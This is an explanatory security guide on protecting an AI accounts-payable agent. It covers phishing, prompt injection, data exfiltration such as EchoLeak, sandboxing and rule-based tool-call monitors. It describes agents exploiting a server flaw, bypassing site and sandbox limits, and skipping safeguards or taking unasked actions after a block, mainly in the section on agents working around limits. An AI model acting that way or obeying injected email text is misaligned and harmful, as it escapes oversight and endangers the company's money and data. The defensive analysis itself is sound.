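### Checking a payment with a call and a second person

Payment fraud often begins with an email that seems to come from a supplier and says its bank details have changed. If a thief has broken into the supplier's mailbox, the email comes from the supplier's real address, and careful reading may reveal nothing wrong.

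A call-back check uses a channel that the thief probably doesn't control. The clerk looks up the supplier's phone number in the company's own records, ignoring any number in the email, and calls the supplier to confirm the new account before changing the register. For Harlow Paper, the call would take a few minutes and would expose a thief who had access only to email.

The source of the phone number matters more than the call itself. A thief can write in March to update Harlow Paper's phone number and in June to update its bank account, so a change of phone number needs its own check. Early in 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call that fraudsters had arranged, using computer-generated imitations of senior colleagues.

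Dual approval requires one person to enter a payment and a second to release it. The payment software can enforce part of this by holding each payment until two different accounts have approved it, so one stolen login is not enough to move money. Noticing that an invoice is false still depends on the second person's judgement.

If two people each miss 10% of false invoices, only 1% get past both if their mistakes are independent, which is unlikely when they look at the same convincing document. If the second person catches only half of what the first misses, 5% get through. The second person helps more by comparing the account number with the register than by rereading the invoice, and software can make that comparison every time. Approvers also get tired, and this gets worse when an agent produces the requests.

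Large trials of call-backs and dual approval are hard to find, so the case for them rests mainly on how they work. These checks help only if staff can't skip them. An instruction in a manual to "always call the supplier" is closer to training than to enforcement. It becomes a control when the payment system blocks a new account number until a second person has recorded the call, though the software still can't verify that the call took place.

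### Training and enforcement, for people and for agents

| Control | What it changes | Evidence | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training staff | How often people fall for an email | 1.7 points fewer failures in the trial by Ho and colleagues | A more convincing email |
| Training models | How often a model obeys injected text | Large gains from one model generation to the next | Repeated attempts and adaptive attacks |
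| Enforcement for staff | Where a login works and which payments can leave | Hardware keys held at Google and Cloudflare | Stolen sessions, account recovery, help-desk deception |
| Enforcement for agents | Which tool calls run | Aljumaily and colleagues found that permissions bound to the task stopped nearly every attack | Loose rules, and harm that the rules allow |

Training has worked much better on models than on people. Developers can train a model on many thousands of attacks and give every customer the improved version, whereas a company has to teach each employee separately, and most employees close the training page. The poor results of phishing lessons are therefore weak evidence that training models is futile. The two are more alike in that neither kind of training limits the damage when it fails.

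### Agents facing phishing emails

Phishing needs no injected command, so a false story may still mislead a model that ignores such commands. In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) tested email agents using only persuasion, without fake system messages or orders to ignore earlier instructions. Each agent read an email and chose an action, such as reporting it, replying or providing the requested information.

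Six agents caught every phishing email from older public collections and complied with none. The researchers then had one language model repeatedly revise the instructions that a second model used to write new emails. They kept a revision only when the agent under attack did worse. Agents running on Qwen3.7-Plus and Kimi K2.5 often missed the resulting emails and complied with them. Those running on Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 missed many but complied less often. Gemini 3.5 Flash did fairly well, and Claude Sonnet 5 caught every email, including those adapted to the other models.

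The researchers also combined what had worked into a single set of instructions, used it to write new emails, and tested them on nine more agents. Four of the nine detected fewer than 10% of the emails and complied with more than 45%. The batches were small and several of the models already have successors, but the differences between models are too large to ignore. A company that picks its model on price could end up with an assistant that hands over a password when an email asks for one.

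The emails that worked best presented the request as the next step in a job already under way. In one, a supposed colleague discussed a data migration and then asked for an access token to finish the setup. When the researchers replaced this framing with authority and urgency, GPT-5.4's detection rate rose from 25% to 100%. Similarly, in San Diego, the password reset email warning of a suspended account fooled far fewer people than the routine notice about vacation policy. The pattern isn't universal. In the study by Gordon and colleagues, messages posing as IT notices had the highest median click rate of any category, at 18.6%.

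People may write more effective scams than models do. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports that scams written by people succeeded 84.3% of the time against an agent running on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, compared with 31.3% for the best scams written by a model. The models tended to ask for $30,000 straight away, whereas a human scammer might start with $50 and build up.

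None of this shows whether people or agents are easier to fool. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) compares human failure rates of about 9% to 20% with rates above 97% for email agents. But the human figures come from ordinary phishing simulations, whereas the researchers optimised the prompt settings behind the agent figure to make the agents fail. Tan and colleagues used no human participants. A fair test would send the same emails to clerks and to agents with the same job and authority, and let the attacker adapt to both.

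### Where agents and people differ

An agent is easier to confine than a person. If the accounts assistant has four tools and no other way to act, it can't get around a rule that blocks payments to unlisted accounts. A clerk who runs into the same rule can phone the bank or ask a colleague for an exception, and a persuasive thief will suggest both. The assistant also doesn't get tired and careless, as a clerk can.

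Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose an email has a 10% chance of fooling each of 20 clerks, independently. It will probably fool somebody, but on average only two of them. If the clerks are replaced by 20 identical assistants that always react alike, the email has a 90% chance of fooling none of them and a 10% chance of fooling them all. The average is still two, but the failures happen together. Real copies vary a little, because their outputs are partly random and their inboxes differ, so their failures coincide less often than in this example.

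The attacker can also test drafts on a rented copy of the model and send only the one that works best, which is roughly what Tan and colleagues did. A thief can't test many drafts on the clerk, because the clerk would remember the earlier ones and probably tell someone.

The habit of reporting suspicious emails is valuable. In the 15-month study by Lain and colleagues, about 10% of the reports on a simulated email arrived within five minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. The researchers estimated that if a phishing campaign reached 100 people in a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 would report it, and the first report would very likely come within five minutes. Staff reports in the last five months of the study led to the discovery of 252 real phishing campaigns. Rozema and Davis found that for 9 of 17 simulated emails, somebody reported the email before anybody clicked on it. Training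 made no significant difference to this.

Reporting works because an email that fools one clerk can look odd to another. A company can give its agents a tool for reporting suspicious mail, but if every inbox runs the same model, the other copies may not report an email that fools one of them. Human reports can protect the agents too, if the company delays payments long enough for someone to act on the reports. If an agent pays within seconds of opening an invoice, a report five minutes later comes too late. A one-hour hold on first payments to a new account would give a clerk a chance to stop the transfer.

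## Limiting what the agent can read, reach and change

An agent can misuse only the access it has. If the accounts assistant could not open the supplier register, the stranger's note could not make it leak the register, however well written. These limits apply to everything the agent does, whereas rules on single tool calls apply to one action at a time.

### Taking an inventory

Before a company can decide what to take away from the agent, it needs to list every source the agent reads, every secret it can reach and every effect it can have. For the accounts assistant, these lists are longer than you might expect from its four tools.

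| | Obvious entries | Entries that are easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sources it reads | Emails, the clerk's requests, the register | Attachments, supplier names that outsiders chose, the descriptions that come with its tools |
| Secrets it can reach | Suppliers' bank details, the credentials for the bank and the mail server | Password-reset links that arrive in the inbox |
| Effects it can have | Sending mail, paying invoices | Links and images in its answers, contracts that a payment renews |

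OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, describes an invoice agent that notices a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but renewing commits the company to a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do.

OpenAI distinguishes an agent's reachable surface, which is everything it can access and do, from its effective blast radius, which is the harm still possible with the controls in force. Suppose the bank caps the assistant's payments at £50,000 a day and a clerk reviews them once a week. A thief could take up to £350,000 before anyone looked. Cutting the cap to £5,000 would reduce that to £35,000 without improving the model, though a person would then have to pay the larger invoices.

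Inventories also go out of date. A read-only connection to another service may gain write access after an update. OpenAI advises companies to keep new actions switched off until someone has reviewed them.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Some kinds of access are much more dangerous together than separately. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that let an attacker steal data when an agent has all of them: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The attacker puts instructions in the untrusted content, and the agent follows them by fetching the private data and sending it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents this attack.

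Willison listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this kind of flaw, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. The vendors fixed most of the flaws quickly, usually by closing the route the data had taken. Those fixes don't protect people who themselves connect tools from different makers, and Willison advises them to avoid the combination entirely.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta holds, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

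- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it changes state or communicates externally.

Meta's Rule of Two covers more kinds of harm than the trifecta. It covers the stranger's theft of £9,600 because the bank is a sensitive system and a payment changes its state. The trifecta doesn't describe this theft, since the assistant needs no private data to make the payment.

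Meta also accepts an agent with all three properties if a person approves its actions or another reliable check validates them. Willison's advice to users has no such exception. Meta lets an agent change its properties during a session, too. For example, an agent could research on the open web and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This switch has to be one-way because what the agent read on the web stays in its context.

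Meta says that following the rule reduces the severity of the risk deterministically. This is true only if code removes the property the agent is supposed to lack. An assistant whose prompt tells it not to send mail can still send it. Meta also acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent spam, false information in an agent's answers, or approval by a user who hasn't read the request. Both rules count capabilities without considering how much access each one gives, so an agent that can see one supplier's address scores the same as one that can see the whole register.

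### Splitting the accounts assistant

The accounts assistant breaks both rules. `read_mail` gives it two of the three capabilities, because the inbox holds both strangers' messages and the company's own correspondence. Either `send_mail` or `pay_invoice` adds the third capability on Meta's list.

The company can split the work between two agents, a reader and a payer. The reader's only tool is `read_mail`. For each invoice, it fills in a form with the supplier's number, the invoice number and the amount. Ordinary code then rejects any form that contains anything except digits. The payer receives the clerk's request and the forms that pass. It has the other three tools but never sees the text of an email.

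When the stranger's email arrives, the note below the total reaches only the reader, which cannot pay anyone, send mail or open the register. The reader may still follow the note and fill in the form falsely. If the form lists an unknown supplier number, the payer finds no match in the register. If the form lists £9,600 owed to Harlow Paper, the payer may overpay Harlow Paper, and the company can ask for the money back. The stranger gets nothing, because the form has no field for a bank account and the payer must take the account from the register.

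This design satisfies the Rule of Two only if the rule is read loosely. The amount on the form came from an email, so the payer still processes an untrustworthy input, and the amount may be false. But a string of digits can't contain an instruction, such as one to email the register to an auditor. Adding a comments field would undo most of the benefit, because a comment could contain one. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) warns of a related mistake, in which the main agent trusts a helper agent's reports more than raw tool output. The main agent then trusts hostile text that gets through the helper more than it would have trusted the same text in the email.

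The split makes the assistant less useful. The payer can't answer a supplier's question because it never reads the question. The reader can draft a reply, but the clerk has to send it. Credit notes and disputed bills that don't fit the form also go back to the clerk.

### Permissions and credentials

A red team attacks systems at their owner's request to find the weaknesses first. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, published in 2026, describes six months in which the company's red team assessed agents ranging from simple coding tools to assistants that run all day. The agents that the team could exploit typically had the same four failures:

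- people who should not have had access could use the agent
- the agent's tools could run arbitrary code
- nothing restricted its outbound network connections
- it could read secrets stored in plain text.

The most common flaw NVIDIA found was missing access control. Several agents held individual employees' credentials but answered any authorised user on the internal network, so one employee could use another's access through the agent. The remedy is to check who is asking each time the agent fetches data, and to return only what that person may see. This check has to happen before the model reads the data, because a model that has read a salary list may repeat it.

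Limiting the agent to the user's own permissions prevents leaks between colleagues but doesn't stop attacks by outsiders. It takes work to set up, since every request to a data source must identify the employee who is asking, and a job that runs overnight needs an identity of its own. Failures are hard to notice because the agent's answers look normal, and people rarely complain that they saw too much. A company can test for them by logging in as a junior employee and asking the agent for a document that only directors can open.

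Credentials need separate protection because a thief who copies the assistant's bank credential can use it without the assistant. The usual remedy is to keep the real credential in a proxy, a separate program that the agent's requests must pass through. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how this works when Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers and sends work to a code repository. The agent holds a limited credential that only the proxy accepts. The proxy checks that credential and the contents of the request, including which part of the repository the request would change. It then attaches the real credential and forwards the request.

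OpenAI recommends that any credentials agents receive expire quickly and work only for the current task. These limits reduce what someone who steals a credential can do later or from another computer, but a deceived agent can still misuse its access during the task. The company running the agent also has another program to maintain, and long jobs may fail if a credential expires halfway through.

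A credential used on a machine where the agent doesn't run may have been stolen. OpenAI points out that the response requires both stopping the agent and cancelling its credentials, because the first may not cancel credentials the agent has already passed to other services, and the second doesn't stop work already under way.

Blocking the network is not enough to protect a secret that the agent can read. NVIDIA's testers found that some agents revealed credentials in the chat window when network limits prevented them from sending the credentials out directly. Keeping a credential out of the agent's environment prevents the agent from revealing it.

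### Sandboxes and network limits

NVIDIA rates the ability to run arbitrary code as the most damaging of the four failures. The accounts assistant has no tool for running code, and leaving it that way is the simplest protection. If the company later wants it to run scripts on spreadsheets, those scripts should run in a sandbox, where the operating system restricts which files and servers a program can reach.

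A sandbox needs to restrict both file access and network access. According to Anthropic, an agent with open network access could send out any sensitive file it can read, and an agent with open file access could escape the sandbox and regain network access. Because a sandboxed agent can do more without asking for permission, Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced Claude Code's permission requests by 84% in internal use.

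Isolating an agent can make it harder for administrators to monitor and less reliable. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one. The security software that companies install on staff computers can't monitor activity inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve records of what happened, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. In an early version, the whole agent ran in the virtual machine, so users couldn't use Cowork at all when the machine failed to start.

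If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, the program by default shows a warning and runs commands without it, according to Anthropic's documentation. A setting prevents this. Companies that rely on the sandbox should turn the setting on, because there may be nobody watching for the warning during an automated job.

The company limits the agent's network access by blocking outbound connections to any server not on an approved list. NVIDIA's testers found that these limits, when done well, forced them to do everything through the agent. This slowed them down and made their attacks less reliable, partly because the agent sometimes began to refuse their requests.

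An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows why these limits matter even for a well-trained model. A tester emailed an employee a set of instructions to paste into Claude Code. The instructions looked like routine setup work, but one step was to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude carried out the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic explains that its trained defences look for actions the user didn't intend, and here the user had supplied the instructions. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and outbound connections would have stopped the theft.

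The main drawback of blocking by default is that somebody has to approve each new destination. If approval is slow, staff may turn to tools that the company doesn't control. A leak to an approved server is much harder to find than a blocked connection, because the log records an ordinary, successful request rather than an error that someone can investigate.

### Data that leaves through an approved channel

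Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their mail and files. In January 2025 the security firm Aim Security found that a single email could make it leak confidential data. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), named after the flaw, reconstructs the attack.

The attacker's email looked like ordinary business correspondence. When an employee later asked Copilot about something confidential, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal files and followed the email's instructions. Its answer contained an item that the employee's screen loaded automatically, without a click, and the request for that item sent the data outside the company.

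A detector had missed the email, and a filter had failed to remove the outside address from the answer. As a last barrier, Copilot's window could load content only from a list of approved servers. The request went to a Microsoft service on that list, and the service passed it on to the attacker.

Copilot had opened only files the employee was allowed to see, so applying the employee's permissions did not help. It also could not send email. Anyone who looked only at its tools could have concluded that it had no way to send data out, and that the trifecta was incomplete.

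Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and knew of no attacks on customers. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The paper also describes a similar leak from ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, in which the data left from the provider's servers, so a company that monitored only its own computers might have seen no trace of it.

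Claude Cowork had a similar flaw. Its approved list included Anthropic's own servers, because the product can't work without them. An outside report showed that instructions hidden in a file could make Claude upload a user's other files to the attacker's account on those servers. Anthropic wrote that "the sandbox worked perfectly," and it now treats approval of a server as permission to use every function the server offers. It fixed the flaw by adding a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own credential. Claude Code's network filter has the same kind of limit. It restricts which servers a program can contact but, according to Anthropic's documentation, doesn't otherwise inspect the traffic.

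For the accounts assistant, the clerk's screen should therefore show the reader's output as plain text, without links or images that load by themselves. The payer's network list has to include the company's mail server, which can deliver a message to any address, so limiting which servers the payer can reach does little to control who receives its mail.

### When the agent works around a limit

An agent can also get past a limit without an attacker, because it is trying to finish its task. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed cases in which Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic attributed most of them to persistence, meaning that when Claude couldn't complete a task as given, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping.

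When a university's online analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview exploited a flaw in the university's server to finish the calculation. Several other models got around limits that Anthropic had placed on its web tools to block unwanted actions such as injection attacks. An agent could therefore weaken a defence against outsiders even if no outsider asked it to.

Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and said that many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks. It still cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its safeguards reliably catch such behaviour. Its new blocking measures stopped every reported case in testing. This is encouraging, but the test used workarounds that Anthropic already knew about, like the fixed lists of attacks that earlier defences passed. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet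 access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic thinks training alone may not prevent unintended actions.

More serious incidents had already exposed weak isolation. In July, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests run without the models' usual cybersecurity safeguards. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence. It now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before each evaluation, and to confirm that the task can be solved, because agents often look for other routes when it cannot be.

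The accounts payer will also be given tasks it can't complete, such as when the clerk asks it to pay a genuine new supplier that isn't on the register yet. If the payer could edit the register, it might add the supplier itself, using whatever account number it could find. Anderson's requirement that nobody can tamper with a reference monitor therefore has to cover the agent as well, even when no attacker is involved. The payer should be able to read the register, but none of its tools or logins should let it make changes.

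OpenAI recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. If the bank refuses payments to accounts outside an agreed list, the limit holds however the agent reaches the bank. The agent also needs an acceptable way to fail, such as returning the invoice to the clerk with a reason. A company can test this by connecting the agent to a simulated bank and asking it to pay a supplier that isn't on the register. If the agent does anything but return the invoice, it may have access it doesn't need.

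## Checking each action against written rules

The accounts payer needs `pay_invoice` to do its job, so the company can't prevent bad payments by removing that tool. The payer is supposed to copy each account number from the supplier register, but a model fills in that argument and could enter a different number. The company therefore also needs code that checks the arguments of each call.

### The check, step by step

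The code sits between the model and the tools, and handles every call in the same way.

1. It intercepts the call before anything runs. The bank accepts payments only from this code, so the model has no other way to pay.
2. It normalises the arguments, which means rewriting them in one standard form. For example, it removes spaces from account numbers, turns the text "1,840.00" into a number, and rejects anything it can't parse.
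3. It looks up any facts the rules need in the company's own records, and ignores what the model claims about them.
4. It compares the call with the rules that forbid something, then with the rules that allow something.
5. It runs the call, refuses it or asks a person. If no rule matches, it refuses.

Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "fail-safe defaults" for refusing any action that no rule allows. If the company forgets to write a rule, a legitimate payment fails and somebody complains. If the default were to allow, the company might learn of the gap from a theft.

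Step 2 matters because the same value can take many forms. Some of the attacks Aljumaily and colleagues tried put a list of recipients where a check expects a single recipient. Others used misleading links. In a link to `harlowpaper.example@thief.example`, the part before the @ is only a user name, and the request goes to the thief's server. The tool must also receive the normalised arguments, or the code might check one value while the bank acts on another.

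The company's payment rule could look like this:

```
pay_invoice(invoice, amount, account)
  allow   if the account is a supplier's account in the register
          and the amount is within that supplier's open order
  ask     if the account is in the register
          but the amount is more than the order has left
  refuse  otherwise
```

Suppose Harlow Paper has one open order, with £2,000 left to pay, and the model makes three calls.

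| Call | Account | Amount | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harlow Paper's genuine bill | In the register | £1,840, with £2,000 left on the order | Allow |
| The stranger's "overdue balance" | Not in the register | £9,600 | Refuse |
| A second bill in Harlow Paper's name | In the register | £2,400, with £160 left on the order | Ask the clerk |

When the code approves a payment, it has to subtract the amount from the order, or it could approve the same bill twice. The rule would still allow a false bill for £150, but the money would go to Harlow Paper, which can return it.

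`send_mail` needs its own rule. If the rule allowed only addresses in the register, the assistant could not have sent the supplier list to the outside "auditor". It could still have sent the list to Harlow Paper, because the rule checks the recipient and not the contents.

Two rules that seem equivalent can behave differently when information is missing. If the register of accounts is offline, "Forbid the payment if the account differs from the register" does not block the payment, because the code finds no difference, while "Allow the payment only if the account matches" does. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) therefore prefer the second form for confirmations and authorisations in *NOMOS*, their system for turning written company policies into rules for agents.

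### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a language for rules like these. Each rule allows or forbids calls to a particular tool when their arguments meet certain conditions. A condition can compare numbers, test whether a value is in a list, or match text against a pattern. Each rule also has a fallback for blocked calls, which can be to stop the agent, ask the user or return an error message. Rules that forbid calls take priority over rules that allow them, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

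The conditions in a Progent rule compare arguments with fixed values, so a rule can't look up Harlow Paper's account number in the supplier register. The number must be in the rule itself, and Progent usually has a language model write it there. Before the agent starts, the model reads the user's request and the list of tools, and writes rules for that task. It may propose changes later, as the agent finds information such as a supplier's account number. The company can also write general rules that apply to every task and that the model can't override.

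Those later changes are risky because the model proposes them based partly on tool results, including emails. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that hostile text in a tool result could lead Progent to relax its rules. Progent's current version therefore compares the old and new rules with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that the rules *P* allow, new rules *P*′ take effect automatically only when *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), meaning that they allow nothing the old rules didn't. Any other change needs approval.

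This guarantee depends on how strict the initial rules are. Suppose those rules let the agent pay any account, and the stranger's note causes the model to restrict payments to the stranger's account. The solver would accept the change, because it only removes permissions.

Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, with GPT-4o both running the agent and writing the rules. Shi and colleagues left out two attacks that steer the agent towards a different but genuine hotel, which they consider outside Progent's scope. They also approved every expansion of the rules automatically, to imitate a careless user, so human review did not contribute to the 1.0%. With the initial rules alone, the rate was 2.5%. When a careful person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, the rate was zero. Only 6% of changes were expansions, so this review might not take much time.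 An attack adapted to Progent did no better than ordinary ones in a small independent test by Narisetty and colleagues.

Yu and colleagues got weaker results from Progent when they compared it with their own system on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They used a smaller open model, gemma-4-26B, for both jobs. Progent cut the attack success rate from 46.5% to 5.6%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 79.2% to 62.5%. Of the 16 attacks that succeeded, 12 came from two bill-payment tasks and four from refund requests. In all of them, the user hadn't given the account number, so a model that saw only the request couldn't write a rule naming the right account.

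The request "Pay the invoices that came in this week" has this gap too. A permanent rule that refers to the register is safer for the accounts assistant than a new rule for each request.

### Rules that a model writes

Persuasive text has no effect on the code that applies the rules, but it may influence a model that writes them. The risk depends on what that model reads. If it reads incoming mail, a stranger can try to change the rules. If it reads only the clerk's request, the stranger has to get the clerk to paste text into that request. If it reads only the company's payment policy, before the agent is in use, the stranger has no obvious way to influence the rules, and a person can review them.

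Yu and colleagues take the last approach. Their model reads a policy and proposes rules five times. Ordinary code checks each rule against the tools' descriptions and repairs or rejects the faulty ones. NOMOS then keeps the rules that appear in a majority of the five attempts. The check is needed because models make mistakes even when nobody is trying to fool them. For example, one policy told a retailer's agent to authenticate the customer before doing anything else. The model wrote a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform the authentication, which would have stopped every conversation at the first step.

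The code repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed rules for an airline's policy and 13% of those for a retailer's. In a separate test without these checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work at all. A larger commercial model made some of the same kinds of mistake.

Other mistakes show up only in use. A telephone company's policy required checking that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model's rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time anyone should send one. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying the rule on recorded sessions. It would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in sessions that had ended successfully. The company running the accounts assistant could replay its own rules on last year's payments before switching the rules on.

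Rules that are too loose are harder to notice, because they don't block honest users. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, had a model translate 372 access rules from English into code. With a single prompt, 15.3% of the results were correct. Breaking the job into steps and testing the output raised this to 50.3%. "Correct" meant that the code ran, met a style checker's standards and passed tests of what to allow and refuse. Code that met all these criteria could still differ from what the rule's writer intended.

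Models can drop conditions from rules, so that a permission for "the assigned nurse" becomes a permission for any nurse. Similarly, "the clerk responsible for a supplier may approve its invoices" could become a rule that lets any clerk approve them.

In *ActGov* (2026), a model revises the rules offline, using tool descriptions, records of honest tasks and past attacks. A solver then checks that the new rules still meet a set of fixed security requirements. This catches revisions that break a stated requirement, but misses those that break a requirement nobody thought to state. As *ToolGuardian* (2026) puts it, "determinism is not the same as correctness." The accounts assistant has only four tools, so the company can write its few rules by hand and use a model to look for cases the rules miss.

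### Four monitors under attack

Aljumaily and colleagues ran their comparison of four monitors, mentioned earlier, in a test environment with 13 tasks and 12 tools. Five tools read data such as emails and files, and the other seven act, for example by sending mail, running commands or changing the settings of industrial equipment. A separate program checked whether each action went beyond what the user had asked for.

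The test with 33 attack variants involved no model. In a second test, two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, did the tasks while reading injected instructions. There were 156 attack episodes for each model and monitor.

| Monitor | What it checks | Variants admitted, of 33 | Attacks carried out, 1.5B model | Attacks carried out, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 33 | 66% | 86% |
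| Tool list | Whether the tool is on a list | 27 | 42% | 67% |
| Naive argument checks | The arguments as written | 18 | 10% | 21% |
| Hardened argument checks | The arguments, with protection against disguised values | 6 | 9% | 22% |
| Task-bound permissions | Whether the current task needs this call, and where confidential data may go | 1 | 1.3% | 7.7% |

Even with the strictest monitor, the two models proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of episodes, but the monitor stopped nearly all of these calls. Fourteen attacks got through, 2 with the smaller model and 12 with the larger. All of them came from one task, in which the injected text told the agent to falsify a report on pressure readings. The task required the agent to write that report, so the monitor allowed the call. For the accounts assistant, the equivalent would be a false summary for the clerk.

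Hardening the argument checks made almost no difference with the real models. The attacks in that test were fixed in advance, and nobody disguised the arguments to get past a particular monitor. A company that tested only against such attacks could wrongly conclude that naive checks are good enough.

In the simulation, a formula with assumed values determined whether the model obeyed the attacker, while the monitors were the same working code. Attackers who adapted by varying the arguments over as many as 25 attempts beat the naive checks in 85% of campaigns and the hardened ones in 31%. Aljumaily and colleagues also simulated a model entirely under the attacker's control. The strictest monitor still prevented every severe action, although something unauthorised happened in 23% of episodes.

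The strictest monitor's low scores were partly due to the test's design, because its permissions were identical to the judging program's definition of an authorised action. A company using a real monitor has to work out for itself what each task requires, and it will get some of this wrong.

### Missing rules and excessive rules

Aljumaily and colleagues simulated incomplete rule sets by randomly removing rules from the strictest monitor. They scored each episode by the worst action the attacker achieved, on a scale where writing a false file counts as 3 and sending out confidential data counts as 10. With the attacker in full control of the model, average harm was 10 with no rules, 5.3 with 40% of them, 1.6 with 80% and 0.7 with all of them. Removing a fifth of the rules more than doubled the average harm. These numbers depend on the researchers' severity scale and choice of tasks, so they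 are better evidence that missing rules increase harm than of how much they increase it.

In that simulation, a missing rule let attacks through. With refusal as the default, a missing rule would block legitimate work instead. But that default doesn't help when a rule exists and lacks a necessary condition. In their banking tests, Yu and colleagues allowed payments to anyone in the account's transaction history. No money reached the attacker's account, but in 11 of 140 attack cases, an agent running on Llama-3.3-70B followed injected instructions to pay people already in the history. These payments totaled $41,250, including four of $10,000 in a task where the user had only asked a question. The accounts assistant's limit on open orders protects against this kind of loss.

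A rule can also fail because it uses the wrong name for a tool's argument. Some of Yu and colleagues' rules read an argument called `recipient`, but several tools had no argument with that name, so the rules never took effect. On AgentDojo's chat tasks, 15 of 105 attacks succeeded. Correcting the mismatch stopped all of them, but it also cut the share of ordinary chat tasks completed from 57.1% to 14.3%. The corrected rules allowed an action only if the user had named its target, and most chat tasks involve people, channels or links that the agent finds by reading.

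Yu and colleagues' final rules had very different costs in AgentDojo's four settings.

| Setting | Attack success without rules | With rules | Ordinary tasks completed without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Chat | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Office | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

AgentDojo has no policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote the ones behind these rules, knowing what the attacks were. The rules may also hinder agents more than the table suggests. *AgentDyn* (2026) finds that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way, so the benchmark rarely penalises rules that are too rigid.

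Invoice tasks resemble the chat tasks in that the clerk doesn't name the suppliers and the assistant finds them by reading. The supplier register mostly solves this problem by giving the code a list of approved suppliers that no email can change. A person still has to add new suppliers, and the delay would affect a company with many one-off suppliers more than one with a few dozen regular ones.

### What the agent does after a refusal

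When a tool call is refused, the model receives the refusal as the call's result and chooses its next action. Progent's default message includes the reason and an instruction to try other tools or arguments and continue with the user's task. This helps when the agent has made a mistake, but it is dangerous if another tool can produce the same effect without the same check.

When an action is blocked, agents sometimes take another one that the user didn't ask for. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, a user asked the agent to delete file 11, and the code blocked the deletion. The agent then deleted file 1, which the code allowed because the number 1 appeared in the user's request, although only as a list number.

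*The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined what agents do when a safeguard fails. The agents had to complete a protective step before acting, such as scanning a file before uploading it, and the researchers made the service for that step fail. In 41 of 249 runs, the agent went on without the protection. When the failures hit services at random, this happened in 9 of 247 runs. In 39 of those 50 runs, the agent still finished the task, so a company that checked only the outcome would not have noticed the missing protection. Many agents also skipped the protective step when nothing had failed, in about a third of ordinary runs.

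Ma and colleagues then had code check for the protection immediately before each sensitive action. They recorded 97 losses of protection in runs without this enforcement and none in runs with it. A working check should produce this result, so it is more useful to know that some models completed more tasks when the refusal came with guidance. When the protective service failed, GPT-4o mini completed 25.7% of its tasks if the code only blocked the action, and 63.6% if the code also told it how to meet the requirement safely. DeepSeek Flash went from 77.8% to 100%. The gain for GPT-4o mini is statistically uncertain, and some models gained little.

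For the accounts assistant, a good refusal message would say that the account doesn't match the register and that the agent should return the invoice to the clerk. The company should write this message in advance and keep wording from the email out of it, because the message also goes into the model's input.

An earlier approval should not cover a changed payment. In Ma and colleagues' payment tests, raising a fee from 20 to 21 made the approval invalid, even though the new fee was within the permitted limit. They also tested payments and other sensitive actions whose approver lost authority after the agent had made its plan. Code that checked authority again at execution rejected all 112 of these actions, while code that relied on the earlier check rejected none. Yu and colleagues go further by making each confirmation valid for only one attempt, so an agent whose payment fails needs a new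 confirmation before it tries again.

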